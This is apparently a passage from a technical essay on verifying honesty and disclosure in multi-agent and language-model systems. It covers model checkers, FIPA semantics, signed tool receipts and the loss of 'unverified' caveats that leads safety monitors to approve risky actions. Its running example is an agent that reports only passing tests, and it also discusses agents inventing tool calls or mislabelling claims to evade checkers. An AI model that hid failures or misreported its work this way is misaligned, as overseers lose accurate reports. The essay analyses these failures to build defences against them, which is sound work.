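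- No induced false belief, G ¬(B_b p ∧ ¬p): b never believes p when it is false, provided that b had no false belief at the start.

Sincerity excludes both lies and bluffs. Unlike the definition of withholding, disclosure includes a duty, O_ab p, and leaves out the speaker's intention. The designer has to write out these duties.

A requirement to disclose a fact "eventually" is weak. A seller who admits to a faulty brake after ten years has met it, and an observer can't prove a violation from a finite log, because the message might still arrive. A deadline, such as one day, rules out long delays and lets an observer detect violations.

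The third requirement counts every false belief that b acquires as a fault of the protocol, which is justified only if nothing else in the model could mislead b. Facts that can change also need dates, or b's belief that a test has passed could become false when someone repeats the test.

A protocol can meet the first two requirements and still fail the third. If agent a's thermometer is broken, a may sincerely report every reading and give agent b false beliefs.

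### An agent that reports only passes

Suppose an agent is responsible for a software safety test, which is in one of three states: not run, passed or failed. The agent is obliged to tell the hearer the result if it has run the test, but its policy is to report a pass and otherwise say nothing. The hearer initially considers all three states possible.

We can model silence at the deadline as an event whose precondition is that the test has not passed. A hearer who knows the policy recognises this event, so the update removes only the world where the test passed. If a hearer instead assumes that the agent would report any result, his arrows lead from this event to a different one, *nothing to report*, whose precondition is that the test has not been run.

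| State of the test | Report | Sincerity | Disclosure | Hearer who takes silence to mean "not run" | Hearer who knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not run | none | holds | holds | correctly believes "not run" | undecided between "not run" and "failed" |
| passed | "passed" | holds | holds | correctly believes "passed" | correctly believes "passed" |
| failed | none | holds | fails | falsely believes "not run" | undecided between "not run" and "failed" |

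Sincerity holds in every row because the agent never says anything it does not believe, so anyone who checked only its statements would find nothing wrong. After a failed test, however, the agent breaks its duty to disclose by staying silent, and the hearer who trusts that silence forms a false belief.

Publishing the policy would prevent the false belief, but the protocol would still not meet the disclosure requirement. If the hearer also learns that the test has been run, he can infer from the agent's silence that the test failed, even though the agent never stated the result. A designer who cares only about what the hearer ends up knowing could therefore replace F C_ab p with F B_b p in the disclosure requirement.

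The simplest repair is to report failures too, so that the agent is silent only when the test has not been run. Both hearers then draw the right conclusion, as long as every message arrives. If the protocol's description allows messages to get lost, a model checker will find a run in which a failure report is lost and the trusting hearer again believes the test has not been run. The agent should therefore report by the deadline whether the test passed, failed or was not run, and the hearer should treat silence as a sign that something has gone wrong.

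An agent can also mislead by repeating a test. If it runs an unreliable test five times, gets one pass and reports only that pass, its report is sincere. The disclosure requirement prohibits this only if the agent must tell the hearer the result of every attempt.

### Sincerity in agent communication languages

In the 1990s, developers wanted software agents from different companies to be able to talk to one another, so they designed standard languages for agents' messages. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents published one of the best known. Its standard, FIPA (2002), defines 22 kinds of message, and an agent i may send *inform* with content p to agent j only if

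B_i p ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j p ∨ Uif_j p)

The first part is a sincerity condition. Bif_j p means that j believes p or believes ¬p, and Uif_j p means that j leans one way without being sure. The second part therefore means that i does not believe that j already has a view about p.

An agent that receives *inform* is entitled to believe that the sender believes p and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver does believe p depends on how much it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability. A footnote acknowledges that agents sometimes have reasons to be insincere, such as keeping a secret, but places those cases outside the standard's scope.

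The standard offers an alternative to misleading silence. An agent that is asked whether p is true and does not want to reveal it sends a *refuse* message. In the test example, this would leave the hearer undecided and aware that the agent was withholding something.

The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody outside an agent can check whether it satisfies conditions like these. Suppose an agent sends a message saying that it is raining. Most programs have no data structure labelled "beliefs" in which we could look for the word "raining", and two programs with identical belief structures might behave quite differently. If the programmer's description settles what the program believes, the programmer can make any program comply just by describing it as compliant.

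Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, raised a similar problem. Testing whether a program conforms to FIPA's language requires attributing beliefs and intentions to it, and no one knew how to do this for programs in general. Wooldridge therefore defined knowledge in terms of the program's states. An agent's local state consists of the point it has reached in its program and the values of its variables. The agent knows p if p is true in every reachable state of the system where the agent has the same local state. An agent may then send *inform* with content p only if it knows p.

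Wooldridge illustrates this with an eight-line program that has one variable, x. The program sets x to 5. Its third line would falsely announce that x is not 5, but the second line always skips it. The program then promises not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7. It adds one to x until x reaches 7, then makes the announcement. To check that the program respects the language, a verifier has to work out which lines can run and the value of x at each, but does not need to find any beliefs in the code.

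This condition is stricter than sincerity, because knowledge implies truth. An agent that sincerely reports a wrong temperature because its thermometer is broken violates it. The method also requires access to the program, which companies often have good reasons to keep secret. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, calls a semantics verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. An observer who has only the agent's messages could not do this with the 1999 definition.

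### Public commitments

Singh's alternative was to define messages by the commitments they create. Somebody who bids at an auction is committed to paying even if he never intended to. Similarly, a protocol can commit a seller agent that quotes a price to honouring it if the buyer replies in time, and to quoting the same price to everyone who asks within a certain period. Singh offers the second rule as a form of sincerity. An observer can check it by comparing messages, without knowing what the seller believes the item is worth.

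*Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2013) makes the same argument about banks that settle trades. A traditional protocol lists the messages the banks exchange and leaves each bank to interpret them. A protocol with public meanings also states that settling a trade discharges the commitments the trade created, so an outsider can tell whether a bank has complied.

Commitments are easier to check than beliefs, but keeping a commitment is different from being honest. An agent that announces that a test passed without looking at the result, and happens to be right, has kept a commitment to report results accurately even though it was bluffing, while an agent that sincerely relays a wrong result has broken that commitment.

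An observer also needs to know when a commitment applies. Suppose the test agent commits to publishing each result within a day. If only the agent can see whether a test has been run, an observer cannot tell whether the agent hid a failed test or no test took place. The commitment can be enforced only if each test leaves a record that the agent does not control.

### What model checkers verify

MCMAS is an open-source model checker for systems of several agents. Its user describes each agent by its possible local states, the actions available in each state and how those actions change the state (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi 2015, *MCMAS*). MCMAS defines knowledge in the same way as Wooldridge, and a formula passes if it is true at every initial state. Formulas can also express what a group of agents can bring about whatever the other agents do. A designer could use this to check whether an agent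 has a way to mislead a hearer, much as an epistemic planner does.

The dining cryptographers protocol is a standard test case for such tools. Three cryptographers learn that somebody has paid anonymously for their dinner. They want to find out whether it was one of them or their employer, without exposing a colleague who paid.

1. Each pair of cryptographers tosses a coin that only the two of them can see.
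2. Each cryptographer announces whether the two coins she can see match. If she paid for dinner, she announces the opposite of what she sees.
3. If an odd number of them say that their coins differ, one of the cryptographers paid. Otherwise the employer did.

There are four possible payers and eight ways for the coins to land, which gives 32 initial states. Suppose the first cryptographer did not pay but one of the others did. The model checker then has to confirm that, after the announcements,

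K_1(paid_2 ∨ paid_3) ∧ ¬K_1 paid_2 ∧ ¬K_1 paid_3

is true, so that she knows one of her colleagues paid without knowing which. With n cryptographers there are (n + 1) × 2ⁿ initial states, or about 22 million for twenty. Model checkers therefore store large sets of states in compressed form. *Logic Column 19* (2007), a survey of such methods, cites several studies of this protocol, and *Automated Verification of Quantum Protocols using MCMAS* (2012) extends the approach to protocols that use quantum information.

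If we take the payer's announcement about her coins literally, it is false and the protocol violates sincerity. But nobody acquires a false belief, because everyone knows the rule and doesn't treat the announcement as a straightforward report about coins. The test agent, by contrast, makes only sincere statements but misleads one of its hearers.

MCMAS cannot check the third requirement directly, because its knowledge operator obeys axiom T. If we wrote the requirement with K_b in place of B_b, it would be true of every protocol, including the one that reports only passes. The designer can get round this by adding a variable for the hearer's conclusion. In the test example, the trusting hearer's program sets *concludes_not_run* to true if the deadline passes in silence. MCMAS can then check

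G(concludes_not_run → not_run)

and will find the run in which the test failed. The result depends on the designer having described the hearer's habits correctly.

An agent in MCMAS remembers only what its local state stores, so the designer must also make sure the hearer's state includes the deadline. MCK, another model checker for time and knowledge, lets the user choose whether agents remember everything they have observed. SMCDEL works with dynamic epistemic logic and checks a formula after a given series of announcements or other events, so it suits a protocol with a known number of steps better than one that runs indefinitely. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (2025) studies ways of storing the models that such a checker uses.

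Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, took another approach with MABLE, a programming language in which every agent has explicit lists of beliefs, desires and intentions. These beliefs can be false, for example when an agent does not notice that another agent has changed a shared quantity. MABLE can therefore check for false beliefs without an extra variable. Its compiler translates the program and the formulas into input for SPIN, an established model checker. Wooldridge and colleagues used MABLE to verify that agents conform to a communication language, which they believed nobody had done with a model checker before.

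In MABLE, the meaning of each message is in a separate file that the designer can change. A sincere version of *inform* could look like this:

```
i: inform(j, phi)
(believe i phi)
(believe j (intend i (believe j phi)))
```

The second line is a precondition, and the third is the effect on the receiver. An agent that tries to send a message before the precondition is true must wait. This guarantees sincerity in MABLE's sense, but an agent that never comes to believe phi will wait forever. If the designer makes the precondition always true, as Wooldridge and colleagues do in one example, agents can say anything, and the model checker can test whether they ever say what they do not believe.

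MABLE does not fully answer Singh's objection. Anyone with the code can inspect its agents' beliefs, but only because the language requires programmers to write them that way. The designer still has to ensure that an agent acts on the beliefs in its list.

### When the agent is a language model

Wooldridge's definition of knowledge can be applied to a language model, but the result is not very useful. The model's local state is its fixed weights and the text it has been given, so by definition it knows everything that text guarantees to be true. If page 300 of a log shows that a test failed, the model counts as knowing this, even if it behaves exactly as though it had never read the page. If it then reports that the test passed, we cannot use the definition to tell whether the report is a lie or an oversight.

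A model checker also cannot explore everything a language model might do. Lomuscio and colleagues note that methods for reducing the number of states have made it possible to verify systems with 10²⁵ states or more. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts just a thousand fragments long.

The designer can avoid both problems by assuming nothing about the model. In the description of the protocol, the agent may send any permitted message at any time, and an ordinary program, which we can call the gateway, decides what to deliver. Sincerity cannot be proved for such an agent, since it is free to say things it does not believe. The designer can replace it with

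G(gateway delivers "passed" → there is a record of a pass)

If this is true for an agent that can do anything, it is true for a liar, an honest agent and one that writes at random. The gateway could also send every recorded failure directly to the hearer, which would ensure disclosure without the agent's cooperation.

### Checking claims against signed records

For this to work, the agent must not be able to forge the records. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that produces such records for agents that use tools, such as an email search.

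1. The agent requests a tool. The surrounding program runs it and creates a receipt, which includes the tool's name, the time, the number of results and some key facts from the output.
2. The program signs the receipt with a secret key that the language model cannot see.
3. The language model writes its answer and labels each claim by its source, for example direct tool output, inference from that output, or an outside source.
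4. A checker compares the claims with the receipts. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, the checker flags the claim.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in four languages, inserting a false or unsupported claim into two thirds of them and leaving the rest clean. NabaOS caught 91 per cent of the inserted claims and raised false alarms in 4 per cent of the clean scenarios. The best rival method, a trained classifier, caught 68 per cent and raised false alarms in 10 per cent.

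| Type of claim | Caught by NabaOS |
|---|---|
| Refers to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Says that nothing was found when there were results | 91.3% |
| Misreports a fact | 89.1% |
| Misreports the number of results | 87.6% |
| Presents an inference as direct output | 82.3% |
| Cites a source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The overall figure may be slightly too high, because each type appeared equally often and the rates in the table therefore imply an average of about 87 per cent. Both figures are well above those of the rival methods, but the false claims were artificial, and an agent's own false claims may be subtler.

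In the published design, each receipt's signature covers a fingerprint of the tool's output but not the fields for the number of results and the key facts, which the checker compares with the agent's claims. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change those fields without invalidating the signature. To notice the change, the checker would have to recompute the fields from the original output.

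Basu acknowledges other limits. A receipt is valid even if the tool returned wrong data. A misleading paraphrase can escape detection, so NabaOS offers little protection against half-truths. Because the model labels its own claims, it could evade part of the check by consistently labelling its inferences as direct output. An invented tool call would still be detectable because it would have no receipt.

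For the test agent, the most useful feature is that every tool call produces exactly one receipt. A failed test leaves a receipt even if the agent never mentions it, so the checker can distinguish a failed test from one that was not run. Basu points out that the system can detect calls the agent doesn't mention, but none of the 1,800 scenarios tests this. Flagging every omission would produce far too many warnings, because agents make many calls that nobody needs to hear about, so the checker would need the list of duties that the disclosure requirement uses.

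### Losing the word "unverified"

A claim may pass through several agents before anybody acts on it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studied what happens when a later agent relays a message that an action is authorised but drops the caveat that nobody has verified the authorisation.

Hu described 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with verified authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company's data. A language model acting as a safety monitor had to approve or refuse each one. For each action, the request stayed the same and only the accompanying note changed.

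| Monitor | No claim of authorisation | Claim marked unverified | Claim without the marking | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are approval rates. Without the marking, the first four monitors treated a bare assertion almost exactly like a verified one. Mistral-7B approved everything once anyone claimed authorisation, so the marking made no difference. These are mostly small models, and stronger ones may be more careful.

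The marking is often lost by accident. When Hu had language models summarise messages, 10 to 13 per cent of the summaries stated the authorisation as fact. When models compressed messages for storage in memory, 36 to 90 per cent of the compressed versions did so, depending on the model. In a full chain of summariser, memory and monitor, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5 per cent to between 57 and 81 per cent.

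A better summariser preserved the wording about verification 98 per cent of the time, up from 59, but two monitors still approved 43 and 48 per cent of risky actions. The summariser tended to write that the action was authorised and add only at the end that verification was unavailable. Telling monitors to accept only verified authorisation helped two of them, made another worse and led a fourth to reject many legitimate requests.

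Every agent in such a chain might be sincere. If the summariser believes the planner, it is sincere when it says the action is authorised, so checking each message for sincerity would not reveal the problem. The FIPA standard's distinction between "strong" and "weak" proxies would have helped. An agent that passes on another agent's *inform* as a strong proxy must itself believe the content. A weak proxy need not believe it, but then it may not directly inform the next agent that the content is true.

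Hu recommends attaching the verification status to each claim as a separate piece of data, which the monitor reads directly. Hu did not build such a system, but its main requirement is easy to state:

G(monitor receives p marked "verified" → somebody has verified p)

The status has only a few possible values, so a model checker can verify this if ordinary programs copy the status from message to message. It could not verify this if language models rewrote the status as part of the text.

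### Separating proofs from assumptions

Suppose the designer of the test-reporting system adopts all these measures, so that a separate program runs every test and signs the result, the gateway delivers reports in a fixed format, and each claim includes its verification status as data.

| Requirement | What a model checker can prove | What the designer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Reports match the records | the gateway never delivers "passed" without a signed pass | the test gave the right result and the key is secret |
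| Disclosure | every recorded failure reaches the hearer by the deadline | the agent cannot run tests elsewhere, and messages arrive in time |
| Verification status survives | no program in the chain changes "unverified" to "verified" | whoever first marked the claim was right, and the monitor heeds the marking |
| No induced false belief | the modelled hearer never draws a false conclusion | the real hearer interprets reports and silence in the same way |
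| Sincerity | nothing, if the agent may say anything | the agent believes what it says |

The proofs in the first three rows do not depend on what the language model believes, but they apply only to messages that pass through the gateway. If the agent can include comments in its own words, it could report a failure correctly and add that this test often fails for harmless reasons. That remark might be true and still lead the hearer to ignore a real fault. The designer could forbid comments, but the hearer would then lose the useful explanations along with the misleading ones.
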